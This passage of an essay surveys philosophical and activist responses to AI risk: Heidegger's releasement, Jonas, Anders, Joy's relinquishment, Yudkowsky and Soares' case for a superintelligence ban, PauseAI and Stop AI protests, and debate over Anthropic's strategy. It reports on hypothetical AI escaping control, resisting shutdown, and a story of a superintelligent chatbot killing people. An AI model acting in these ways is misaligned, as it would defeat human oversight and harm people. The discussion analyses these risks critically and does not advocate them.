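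Borgmann's distinction is much more usable than "wait", though the picture of the noon meal leaves out the person who had to cook it and wash up every day. A burden is more likely to be good if people choose it and share it. AI delivers text on request and hides almost everything about how it does so, so the distinction suggests letting it fill in a tax return but writing a eulogy oneself. This advice is sensible but would do nothing to stop a system from escaping its operators' control.

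### Heideggerian advice on AI

Thomson recommends "at least briefly stepping back" from the growing demand to do something about AI at once, because people rushing to regain control will not notice what they might learn from their alarm. He doubts that humanity could suspend AI development even if it agreed that it should. Nearly 35,000 people signed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause of at least six months, but the companies carried on. He is also skeptical of predictions of catastrophe, which he thinks borrow heavily from science fiction. But he based this view on the systems of 2023 and 2024, before AI took much part in building its successors, and treated programs that rewrite themselves as speculation about the future.

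Thomson is more respectful of the campaign against nuclear weapons. He credits generations of activists with turning anxiety into a broad consensus against using them, even though states went on developing them. This is hard to reconcile with Heidegger's view that no human organization can direct events in the atomic age. Thomson also jokes that OpenAI's stated mission, to build a superintelligence that can safely solve humanity's problems, takes Heidegger's remark "Only a god can save us" literally.

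In *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), Heman Shakeri, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, applies releasement to machine learning. He suggests that people who build models keep some distance from the picture of the world in those models, recognize when not to deploy a system even though it works, treat metrics as tools, and leave room for what nobody can calculate. He wants students to examine who collected their data and why, and to study cases in which optimizing was itself the mistake.

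One of Shakeri's examples is the common practice of training a model to minimize the average squared error of its predictions. Suppose half the patients with some illness need 2 days in the hospital, half need 10, and the model cannot distinguish the two groups in advance. Predicting 6 days for everyone gives an average squared error of 16, while predicting either 2 or 10 gives 32, so the model will predict 6 even though no patient stays for 6 days. Shakeri grants that better methods can represent both groups, but argues that even these cannot show whether a prediction is what the situation calls for.

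Shakeri is less convincing when he calls the alignment problem a pseudo-problem. He argues that an AI system is an instrument that cares about nothing, so engineers need only calibrate it for the person responsible for using it. But a system that cares about nothing can still pursue an aim nobody intended. Shakeri himself gives the example of a medical triage program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. Engineers may call the fault poor calibration, but they still have to find and fix it, and this becomes harder as systems do more work unsupervised. He also thinks humans must take part in any decision with irreversible consequences, since only humans can suffer from a mistake. This is a good rule, but he doesn't explain how a company could follow it if its competitors didn't.

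Capra (2026), in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, finds a similar attitude in the *Daodejing*, an ancient Chinese classic. One chapter describes a small state whose people leave their boats, chariots and weapons unused, though they could use them if necessary. The whole community takes this attitude, whereas the Memorial Address describes only what each person can do. The chapter does not explain what happens when a neighboring state uses its own weapons.

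### What would change on a given day

Suppose an engineer at an AI company learns that a new model has passed 97 percent of its safety tests, and her manager wants to release it on Friday. The calculative questions are whether 97 percent meets the company's standard and how much a delay would cost. An engineer who had learned releasement would also read through the failures, ask what the tests leave out, and say so if she thought nobody should release the system at all. To do this she must be able to let go of her bonus, her standing with her colleagues and perhaps her job, which for most people is harder than putting down a phone. This ability may be the most useful thing releasement can offer her, because many people join a company intending to leave if it goes too far, and it is easy to keep changing what counts as too far.

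But Heidegger offers no help in drawing that line. A colleague with the same inner freedom might judge the same failures minor and release the model on Friday.

A worried citizen might write her own letters, cook with friends, and spend one day a week without an AI assistant to make sure that she still can. Heidegger would expect a petition for an international halt to achieve nothing, but he gives her no reason not to sign one. Her days would probably be better, but the danger she was worried about would be just as great unless she and many others did more.

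### Heidegger's politics

Critics accuse Heidegger of quietism, of giving people a philosophical excuse for not acting. His record when he did act makes the charge more serious. He became rector of Freiburg University in April 1933, shortly before joining the Nazi party. In November he told the students that Hitler alone was the present and future German reality and its law. He also denounced a colleague, the chemist Hermann Staudinger, to the authorities as politically unreliable. He resigned as rector in 1934.

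In the *Spiegel* interview, Heidegger said he had taken the post reluctantly, to protect the university from something worse. He said he would no longer write what he had written about Hitler, and had stopped saying such things by 1934. Yet in a 1935 lecture course he spoke of the "inner truth and greatness" of National Socialism, and he kept the phrase when he published the lectures in 1953. He also told the magazine that National Socialism had been moving toward an adequate relation to technology, but that its leaders were too limited in their thinking. In *Martin Heidegger e il suo celebre Spiegel-Gespräch*, an article on the interview, Sola (2025) describes the political ambiguities that marked Heidegger's complicity, as well as his intellectual hubris.

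Some of this affects the advice itself. Heidegger's private notebooks, published from 2014 onward, attribute a special gift for calculation to Jews. The Memorial Address does not mention this, and anyone can contrast calculation with meditation without believing it, but Heidegger's own use of the contrast had not always been free of antisemitism. In the speech he also praises rootedness in native soil, a favorite theme of Nazi writers. He laments the Germans who had been driven from their homes but does not mention the people Germany had deported and murdered.

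Heidegger's dialogue about giving up the will dates from the last months of the war, when the cause he had supported was collapsing. He criticized willing in general rather than concluding that he had supported an evil cause. This general criticism made his own choice look like an example of a fault that everybody shares.

### Jonas and Anders

Two of Heidegger's former students, both Jews who fled Germany in 1933, took his worry about technology seriously but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Hans Jonas (1903–1993) came back as a soldier in the British army and learned that his mother had been murdered at Auschwitz. In a 1964 lecture he argued that Heidegger told people to answer the call of Being but gave them no standard for deciding which calls to answer, even though Hitler's had also been a call. The objection also applies to waiting, since a person who doesn't know what they are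 waiting for needs some way to recognize when the wrong thing has come.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas proposed the standard that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He thought earlier ethics had neglected such distant effects because people's actions could not yet have them. His model was the duty of parents to a newborn child, who, like future people, can claim nothing and offer nothing in return.

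Nobody can reliably predict the effects of new technology, so Jonas added a rule that in uncertain cases the worse forecast should get more weight than the better one. Suppose a project has a 95 percent chance of making everyone richer and healthier and a 5 percent chance of ending humanity. Someone who weighs each outcome by its probability might go ahead if the benefits were large enough. Jonas would refuse, because people can live without the improvement and nobody has the right to risk humanity's future for it. He would allow such a gamble only to prevent an equally great evil. This exception causes trouble for the rule, because a company may claim that it has to build a dangerous system before a more reckless rival does. Building the system and not building it could then both end in disaster, and people again have to estimate which disaster is more likely. Even so, Jonas tells them what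 to estimate and who has to justify taking the risk, which Heidegger never does.

Günther Anders (1902–1992) objected in 1948 that Heidegger's philosophy only seemed concrete, because it discussed hammers and workshops but left out hunger, the economy and the modern machine. In his main work, *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), Anders argued that people can now make far more than they can imagine. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people, but nobody can picture, let alone mourn, so many deaths. He concluded that people should train their imaginations and have the courage to be afraid. Heidegger, by contrast, promised them a "wonderfully simple and relaxed" relation to technology.

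Anders also doubted that people can use a device without being affected inwardly. He thought every device has a principle of action built into it, and advised people to have only things whose principles they could adopt as their own. If the engineer's model makes money by keeping lonely people talking, she could ask on Tuesday whether she would treat a lonely friend that way. Anders became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, visited Hiroshima, and corresponded with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot tormented by his part in the attack. But fear can also lead people badly astray, as it did Anders near the end of his life, when he decided that peaceful protest had failed and defended violence against those who threaten humanity.

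### What a defender can answer

Heidegger's conduct in 1933 was the opposite of releasement. He gave himself completely to the Nazi movement, which promised to renew everything at once. Someone who had practiced saying both yes and no, and who could let go of their hopes for a cause, would have been harder to recruit. Readers can draw this lesson even though Heidegger, greatly to his discredit, never publicly applied it to himself.

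A defender can also point out that acting quickly out of alarm has sometimes made things worse. People who feared that others would build advanced AI carelessly founded companies to build it more carefully, and those companies became some of the strongest competitors in the race. Perhaps others would have taken their place if they had held back. Still, founders who could bear not to build the technology would have had another option.

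The best defense of releasement treats it as preparation for the kind of limits Jonas wanted. People seldom agree to restrict something they cannot imagine living without. If a country's citizens have forgotten how to teach, diagnose or govern without AI systems, their legislature is unlikely to vote to switch the systems off, however bad the forecast. If they have kept those skills and feel they could live without the systems, the legislature could vote either way. Heidegger did not make this argument, and he would probably have regarded the vote as one more attempt at control.

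## Opposing one technology by lawful and nonviolent means

Heidegger expected nothing from such votes, but most people who campaign against a dangerous technology are trying to get one held. They believe a society can refuse one technology and keep the others. In the debate about AI, this position owes a good deal to the computer engineer Bill Joy, who came across Kaczynski's argument by accident.

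### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. After a conference in autumn 1998, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book in which he predicted that people would become nearly immortal by merging with robots. The passage that troubled Joy most forecast that people would either become dependent on machines or be ruled by an elite. Only when he turned the page did he learn that it came from Kaczynski's manifesto.

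In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Joy (2000) wrote that one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning". He thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, did not answer his argument.

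Joy agreed that complex systems have unintended effects, as when the overuse of antibiotics produced resistant bacteria, and that many small, sensible advances can add up to a great danger. But he did not accept that industrial society was a mistake. He wrote that the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life, and he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers were careful.

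Joy worried about three technologies in particular: genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules). Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a robot that can build robots makes more of itself. He also thought these technologies would be easier to misuse than nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large facilities. He expected that a small group would soon need only knowledge to cause mass destruction.

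Some people proposed escaping into space, which Joy rejected because most of humanity would stay behind. Others proposed technological shields, such as a swarm of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous ones, but he thought the swarm might attack living things too. The remaining option was what he called *relinquishment*, deliberately giving up research into technologies judged too dangerous. Countries would have to agree on what to give up. Inspectors would have to visit commercial laboratories as well as military ones, on a scale nobody had tried, and companies would have to reveal some secrets in return for new legal protection. Scientists would take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke the rules. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

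His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the international convention of 1972. This precedent is less encouraging than he made it sound, because the convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons program for years after signing it.

Joy's critics doubted that anyone could relinquish these technologies. Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and complained that Joy had ignored people who had studied the subject for years.

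The most capable AI has so far turned out to be easier to control in one respect than Joy expected. It depends on chip factories and large data centers, so it resembles nuclear technology, which he thought inspectors could monitor.

### Winner's experiment

Joy wanted to stop technologies before anyone depended on them, while the American political theorist Langdon Winner considered what to do about those already in use. In 1977 he proposed *epistemological luddism*, and he describes it in the extract reprinted in STS Infrastructures' *Autonomous Technology* as a method of "carefully and deliberately dismantling technologies". People take a system apart, or do without it for a while, to learn what it was doing to them and what they need it for.

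According to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, Winner later recommended this only as a series of "tiny, modest steps". Nordmann sees the pandemic of 2020 and 2021 as an unplanned experiment of the same kind on a very large scale. A hospital could try it by switching off its AI diagnosis system for one week a year. If the doctors managed well, the hospital would know it could drop the system; otherwise, it would know they were losing a skill while there was still time to retrain them. The experiment would measure the dependence that Kaczynski warned about. It would not help with an AI system that could prevent people from switching it off, because they would discover the problem only when it was too late to act.

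### Yudkowsky and Soares on why everyone should stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations working on AI safety, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds it "using anything remotely like current techniques", it will kill everyone.

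Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with the fact that engineers train AI systems instead of writing out the systems' aims. Training rewards certain behavior, but a system can behave well in training for reasons that later lead it to behave differently. Evolution likewise favored people who had many children, yet it produced people who use contraception. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, retells a story from their book about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users talking. Once Mink is superintelligent, it prefers artificial partners of its own design to real people, and it kills the people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real outcome to be stranger, and they think a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity.

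Not everyone finds this convincing. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes the book as a chain of thought experiments and unexamined premises, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the matter open. The comparison with evolution shows that training can miss its target, but not by how much. Unlike evolution, engineers can deliberately test and retrain a system. Alexander himself puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 percent, and he estimates that MIRI puts it at about 95 to 99 percent. But a person can favor a halt without being nearly certain of disaster.

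The disagreement about probability matters most for whether states would keep to a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a government which understood the danger would have no reason to race, because winning would kill its own people too. They concede that a reckless state might gamble if it believed it had a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against superintelligence, similarly argues in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that governments would lose interest if they saw that superintelligence would absorb their power instead of adding to it.

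Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the estimate. Suppose two rival states each assign a value of +10 to being the only one with superintelligence, −10 to being the only one without it, and −100 to everyone dying. The value is 0 if neither builds it, or if both build it and survive. Suppose also that the risk of everyone dying is one percentage point higher if both build it than if only one does.

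| Risk of death if one state builds it | If the rival halts | If the rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Halt 0, build +4.5 | Halt −14.5, build −6 | Build in either case |
| 50% | Halt 0, build −45 | Halt −55, build −51 | Do what the rival does |
| 95% | Halt 0, build −94.5 | Halt −95.5, build −96 | Halt in either case |

Yudkowsky and Soares think governments should place themselves in the bottom row, where a treaty needs almost no enforcement. In the middle row, each government wants a halt but will race if it thinks the other is racing, so inspections that show each what the other is doing may be enough. In the top row, only penalties can keep governments in compliance. These results also depend on how bad a government thinks extinction would be. A government that valued it at −1,000 would refuse to gamble even at a 5 percent risk.

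Because some leaders may still misjudge the danger, Yudkowsky and Soares want the treaty backed by force. The major powers would announce that they regarded any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival, and would attack the project if warnings failed, even at the risk of war. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They also mention North Korea, which built nuclear weapons and has not used them. That comparison counts against their proposal, because the ban did not stop North Korea from building the weapons, and by their own account building a superintelligence once would be enough to kill everyone.

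Yudkowsky's history shows how close this position is to giving up. According to Kraus, he announced in an April Fools' Day post in 2022 that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the problem. Three years later he was asking for a treaty. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that he told *The New York Times* he would count anything less as "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

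### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a much shorter demand on October 22, 2025. Its signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a former president of Ireland. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* soon reported more than 50,000 signatures.

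Many signers want more AI of other kinds. Hardin (2026) collected quotations for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In one, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore asks for rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases. In another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, because it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say could cause extinction.

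The statement is short enough that people who agree about little else can sign it, but it lacks the detail a law would need. It defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Nobody can say exactly when a company's system reaches that threshold, and a company might reach it by accident. A working prohibition would therefore have to stop some systems that are still below the threshold.

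### PauseAI's demands and marches

PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in 2023, proposed a ban on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their developers could guarantee that they were safe (PauseAI, 2024). The ban would cover any model that used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, had more than a trillion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs, and inspectors would track chips, check electricity use and visit data centers. Narrow systems, such as those that detect cancer in images, would remain legal. In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) dropped GPT-4 from the proposal's headline and asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". Companies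 had already released models more powerful than GPT-4, so enforcing the old limit would have meant withdrawing products that people used.

Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes explain the strategy in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They describe a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and believes it, but does nothing because no voter has ever written to her about it. Letters might move her to act when better arguments would not. They say a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them at their conference in Brussels and asked for more public support.

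Advocates of an international pause think it needs public demand, agreement among experts, support from several major governments, a treaty ready to sign, and people organized to act quickly after an event that shocks the public. PauseAI works on public support and leaves drafting the treaty to others. It keeps its marches legal and orderly because it uses them to show politicians how many people care. More than 300 people marched in London in February 2026, and ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026) put a second march, on November 21, at roughly 1,000. Attendance grew quickly, but it is still so small that a member of parliament would hardly notice it in her own district.

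Larger coalitions bring in other aims. On October 20, 2026, a new group, Irreplaceable, organized walkouts in 50 American cities and campuses to demand a freeze on AI. Its partners included a nurses' union and climate groups. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI, some with signs about data centers' water use. Da Rui and Fournes worry that a movement could drift into general hostility to AI. A law that saved water in one county would satisfy some of these protesters without addressing superintelligence.

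### Stop AI's blockades and hunger strikes

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in Pause AI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that Holly Elmore, who leads the separate American group PauseAI US, expelled them because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) traces their approach to British climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion. Stop AI rejects violence, but its members block doors and accept arrest.

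Its demands also go further. In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to permanently ban AI that is generally smarter than people, arguing that no experiment could prove such a system would stay safe forever. It also wants them to destroy every existing model as capable as GPT-4 and to ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Asked whether it wants to ban all AI, it answers "Not necessarily", but it proposes an eventual limit of 10¹² operations for training any neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all modern AI. A recent phone can perform that many in about a second. Training AlexNet, a network that recognized objects in photographs in 2012, took several hundred thousand times more. The limit would therefore outlaw the cancer-detection systems that PauseAI wants to keep.

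On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. In June 2026, a jury convicted one of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, of four misdemeanors. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026), the judge dismissed one charge on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. Kaufmyn had pleaded *necessity*, the defense that a person may break a law to prevent a greater harm when no lawful way to prevent it remains. Russell testified for her, but NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that the jury rejected the defense. Defendants normally have to show that the harm was imminent and that breaking the law could prevent it, which is difficult here because locking an office door does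 not stop computers running in a data center elsewhere.

Stop AI's proposal claims that a small group could "very easily" stop development by repeatedly blocking entrances. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), by one of the group's organizers, is more cautious. It says that a small group can be a nuisance to OpenAI and attract attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. About 20 people came to Stop AI's press conference after Kaufmyn's sentencing, but the group hopes to bring 3.5 percent of Americans, or about 12 million people, into peaceful protest. It takes that threshold from research on movements that overthrew governments.

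A hunger strike needs only one person. In September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside the offices of Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, and called on its staff to end the AI race. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a second strike days later outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive to promise publicly to halt if the other major companies did too, a pledge that would require nothing of the company unless its rivals also made it. Critics asked why Reichstadter had chosen Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution. The tactic puts the most pressure on people who already share some of the striker's fears, and one reply, in the discussion under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, was that many Anthropic employees worry about safety and would argue about the strike among themselves.

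### How these campaigners differ from Kaczynski

Kaczynski would have called nearly all of these people reformers. They accept electricity, modern medicine and large organizations, and many of them work with computers. If they succeeded, people would lose the benefits that superintelligence might have brought, but farms and hospitals would keep working. Their plan would therefore not cause the billions of deaths that his probably would.

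The campaigners also rely on states, which Kaczynski wanted to bring down. Only governments can inspect data centers or sign treaties, and a ban on superintelligence would expand their role. By Kaczynski's definition of freedom, such a ban might make people less free, since another large organization would make decisions for them. The campaigners can reply that he offers no other way to stop a company that wants to build superintelligence.

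### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

Opponents of a pause fear a *computing overhang*. If a pause stops companies from training larger models but they keep buying chips, they will have much unused computing power when it ends. They could then train a far more capable system all at once, and society would miss the chance to learn from intermediate systems.

Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold each year without a pause, while the computing power available for a single run doubles each year during a three-year pause. The first run after the pause could be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as large as the last one before it. Without the pause, the largest run by then would have been 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as large. The pause still delays the most powerful systems, but it replaces several steps with one big one. Better training methods developed during the pause would make that step bigger.

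A government that can impose a pause can also end it slowly. If it let the permitted size grow fourfold a year, companies would need 18 months to use up the eightfold surplus. Governments could also stop the surplus from building up. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, argues that halting AI chip production would be simple because so few suppliers can make the chips. These replies work if the pause ends as planned. If the treaty collapsed, nobody could make the companies go slowly, which is a good reason to limit chips as well as training.

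### Would it bind only the careful?

A voluntary pause has the same weakness as restraint among Kaczynski's forest kingdoms. The most careful developers are the most likely to honor it, and they lose their place to the rest. Da Rui and Fournes agree that pausing alone is no long-term answer, so they want a treaty. PauseAI's proposal is less consistent. It says that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, but also that nobody can expect them to give up their advantage for long unless others do the same.

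Stop AI would begin with the United States, because the leading companies are there, and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully. It says it has "faith" that these people will want what it wants, but an American government could not base its security on that hope. Control over chips is a better answer, because reckless developers who cannot buy them cannot train the largest models, whether or not they have signed an agreement. It works only while the countries that make the chips agree among themselves and developers still need so many chips.

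### How much would governments have to watch?

Today a government could monitor the largest training runs by inspecting a limited number of data centers. Yudkowsky and Soares want to go further. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they defend a ban on some research and a rule that nobody may own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a leading AI chip of 2024. They admit that something would be lost, but nine of these chips cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few people directly.

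The limit would have to keep falling as training methods improved. Eight H100s running for a year can perform roughly 10²³ useful operations, about a hundredth of PauseAI's threshold. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, those eight chips could match a 10²⁵-operation run after about seven years. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller machines or stop people from finding better methods. PauseAI accepts this and proposes limits on publishing training methods and on improving ordinary hardware. It compares these limits to existing bans on illegal pornography. A ban on publishing mathematics would restrict freedom much more than inspections of warehouses full of chips, and the officials who enforced it could abuse their power.

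Supporters can argue that banning research keeps the surveillance small, because the chip limit needs to fall only as fast as methods improve. They can also argue that this loss of liberty is minor compared with extinction, which is true if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent has to weigh it against the chance that a permanent inspectorate backed by armed force becomes oppressive. That person could reasonably support inspecting data centers but oppose censoring research.

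### Kaczynski's objection

Kaczynski argues that campaigners relax after they win, while the knowledge they restricted remains. This counts more against Stop AI than against PauseAI or Yudkowsky and Soares, because Stop AI wants a ban that would have to hold forever. PauseAI asks for time to learn how to build AI systems safely. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the world has gone eighty years without a large nuclear war, and they think another eighty years before superintelligence "might well be enough".

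Da Rui and Fournes partly answer the problem of campaigners who relax. They want a lasting organization to defend a treaty after it passes, as trade unions defend labor laws long after the strikes that won them. Superintelligence is also easier to refuse than the car in Kaczynski's account, which people came to need to get to work, because nobody depends on superintelligence yet. However, people already depend on weaker AI systems, and each improvement makes the next one harder to refuse, so the campaigners have the best chance of a lasting limit if they win it soon. The historical record can show whether any such limit has lasted against strong commercial and military interests.

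## Accepting the technology and trying to shape it

Many people fear advanced AI as much as the marchers do but doubt that governments will agree on a limit in time. They try instead to influence what kind of AI is built, who builds it and how well everyone else can defend themselves. They disagree sharply with one another, and some of them think others are making the danger worse.

### Kelly's case for guiding technology

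Kevin Kelly accepts more of Kaczynski's argument than most admirers of technology would. In *The Unabomber Was Right*, a 2009 post on The Technium, he finds it hard to argue against the passage on drifting into dependence on machines, and adds that people who wanted to turn off the internet would already struggle to do so if others wanted to keep it on. Friends advised him to leave Kaczynski out of *What Technology Wants*, but he quoted the manifesto at length because it often made the case for technology's autonomy better than he could, as he explains in a passage reprinted in Overcoming Bias' *What Tech Wants*.

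Kelly rejects Kaczynski's conclusion because he thinks Kaczynski was wrong about freedom. In his cabin, Kaczynski could do what he liked when he liked, but he had very few options. People in a technological society face more rules but have far more options, and Kelly thinks this makes them freer on balance. Kaczynski would answer that freedom means controlling the necessities of life, regardless of how many options a person has.

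Kelly's better evidence is what people do. Young people in mountain villages in Laos, Cameroon or Bolivia move to the city even though they know they will lose clean air and the support of their families. Even Kaczynski bought his boots, tools and much of his food from shops. This is good evidence that most people prefer what industrial society offers to the life he recommended. It is weaker evidence about where technology is heading, because a migrant chooses between a village and a city as they are now. She can also return if the city disappoints her, but people could not undo a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence.

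In the book, Kelly describes three influences on technology: physical constraints that make some inventions almost certain, accidents of history, and human choice. He cites many cases of inventors who worked separately and had the same idea at about the same time. For example, the American patent office received filings on the telephone from both Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray on the same day in 1876. Somebody was going to invent the telephone, but people could still decide who would own the network and what a call would cost. Kelly compares humanity to a parent, who cannot choose a child's nature but can raise the child well or badly.

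He would therefore rather find a better use for a harmful technology than ban it. Farmers who sprayed the insecticide DDT over whole fields did great damage to wildlife, but small amounts on the walls of houses protect people from malaria. He wants people to try new technologies, watch them continually and correct any harm quickly.

This method suits technologies whose harm people can notice and undo. Kelly, who calls himself a "protopian", says in an interview quoted in Haldar's *Technium* that new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves, so each year is only slightly better than the last. Gains that small make up for small mistakes, but not for even a modest yearly risk of extinction. Suppose life improves by 1 percent a year, but each year there is also a 1 percent chance that a new technology kills everyone. After a century, life would be 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as good, but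 the chance of surviving that long would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent. Since 2.7 × 0.37 ≈ 1, the century of progress gains nothing on average.

In 1995 Kelly bet the writer Kirkpatrick Sale $1,000 that civilization would not collapse by 2020, and the editor they had chosen as judge ruled for Kelly. The result is a reason to distrust forecasts of general collapse, but it is weak evidence about a particular technology that nobody had built when they made the bet.

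### Joining the builders

Anthropic's founders cited their fear of AI as a reason to build it. Dario Amodei and other executives left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction and approach to safety, and started Anthropic in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they wrote that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that they were not confident it would go well. They admitted that almost everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong.

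Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for the frontier to include developers who concentrate on safety than to be left to developers who care less about it. The Hacker News user kouteiheika quotes this passage and replies that the real risk is a technology kept behind closed doors for the rich and powerful.

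A careful company could reduce the danger by studying the most advanced systems, which may fail in ways that weaker ones do not. In *The Checklist*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman writes that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, so falling behind in capabilities would damage that work. A careful company could also influence its rivals. Amodei calls this a "race to the top," in which one company raises the standard for all of them by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He says he has learned repeatedly that this works far better from the frontier. After Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. They might have done so anyway, and if a company drops its promises, rivals that copied them can do the same.

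The claim that somebody will build it anyway does not by itself justify joining. Suppose OpenAI and Google would have built everything Anthropic built, at the same time and with the same safeguards. Then founding Anthropic did neither harm nor good. The argument works only if, without Anthropic, others would have developed the technology just as fast but less safely. Similarly, an engineer who takes a job changes almost nothing if the company would otherwise have hired someone just as able and just as willing to object to a bad release.

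### The arithmetic of joining

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20 percent without the careful company, and that its methods cut this to 18 percent. If its presence also makes everyone race faster, joining reduces the overall risk only if the extra haste adds less than two percentage points. The total would be 19 percent if haste added one point, and 21 percent if it added three.

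Both effects can be broken down further. Suppose the company has a 25 percent chance of building the first system capable of causing the disaster, and its methods would lower that system's risk from 20 percent to 12. If no rival copies the methods, the overall risk falls by a quarter of eight points, which is the two points above. If the methods are also copied by rivals who account for half of the remaining 75 percent chance, the overall risk falls by another three points. Suppose also that each month by which the company brings the technology forward adds half a point to the risk, because there is less time to prepare.

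| Who uses the careful methods | AI arrives 2 months sooner | 4 months sooner | 12 months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the careful company | 19% | 20% | 24% |
| The company and half its rivals | 16% | 17% | 21% |

With these numbers, copying matters more than whether the company itself wins, because it raises the break-even point from four months to ten. Amodei's "race to the top" is therefore the most important part of the case for joining. But a difference of a few months could determine whether the same company is a benefit or a disaster.

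Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Estimates of the starting risk range from almost zero to near certainty. Nobody knows how much present safety methods would reduce the risk from a system far more capable than today's. Nor does anyone know what share of those methods rivals have adopted only because of Anthropic, or how much a month of delay would improve safety.

The speed-up is a little easier to study. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much Anthropic's models are accelerating the company's own research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably explains most of the change. But this estimate compares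 Anthropic with its own past, while the calculation requires comparing the world with Anthropic to a world without it, in which OpenAI might have made the same progress a little later or felt less pressure to hurry.

Another difficulty is that any ambitious founder can use the argument. OpenAI's founders had also said they wanted to develop AI more safely than others would. Each new company may believe it is the most careful, but at most one of them can be right, and they all add to the race.

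### The dispute over Anthropic in 2026

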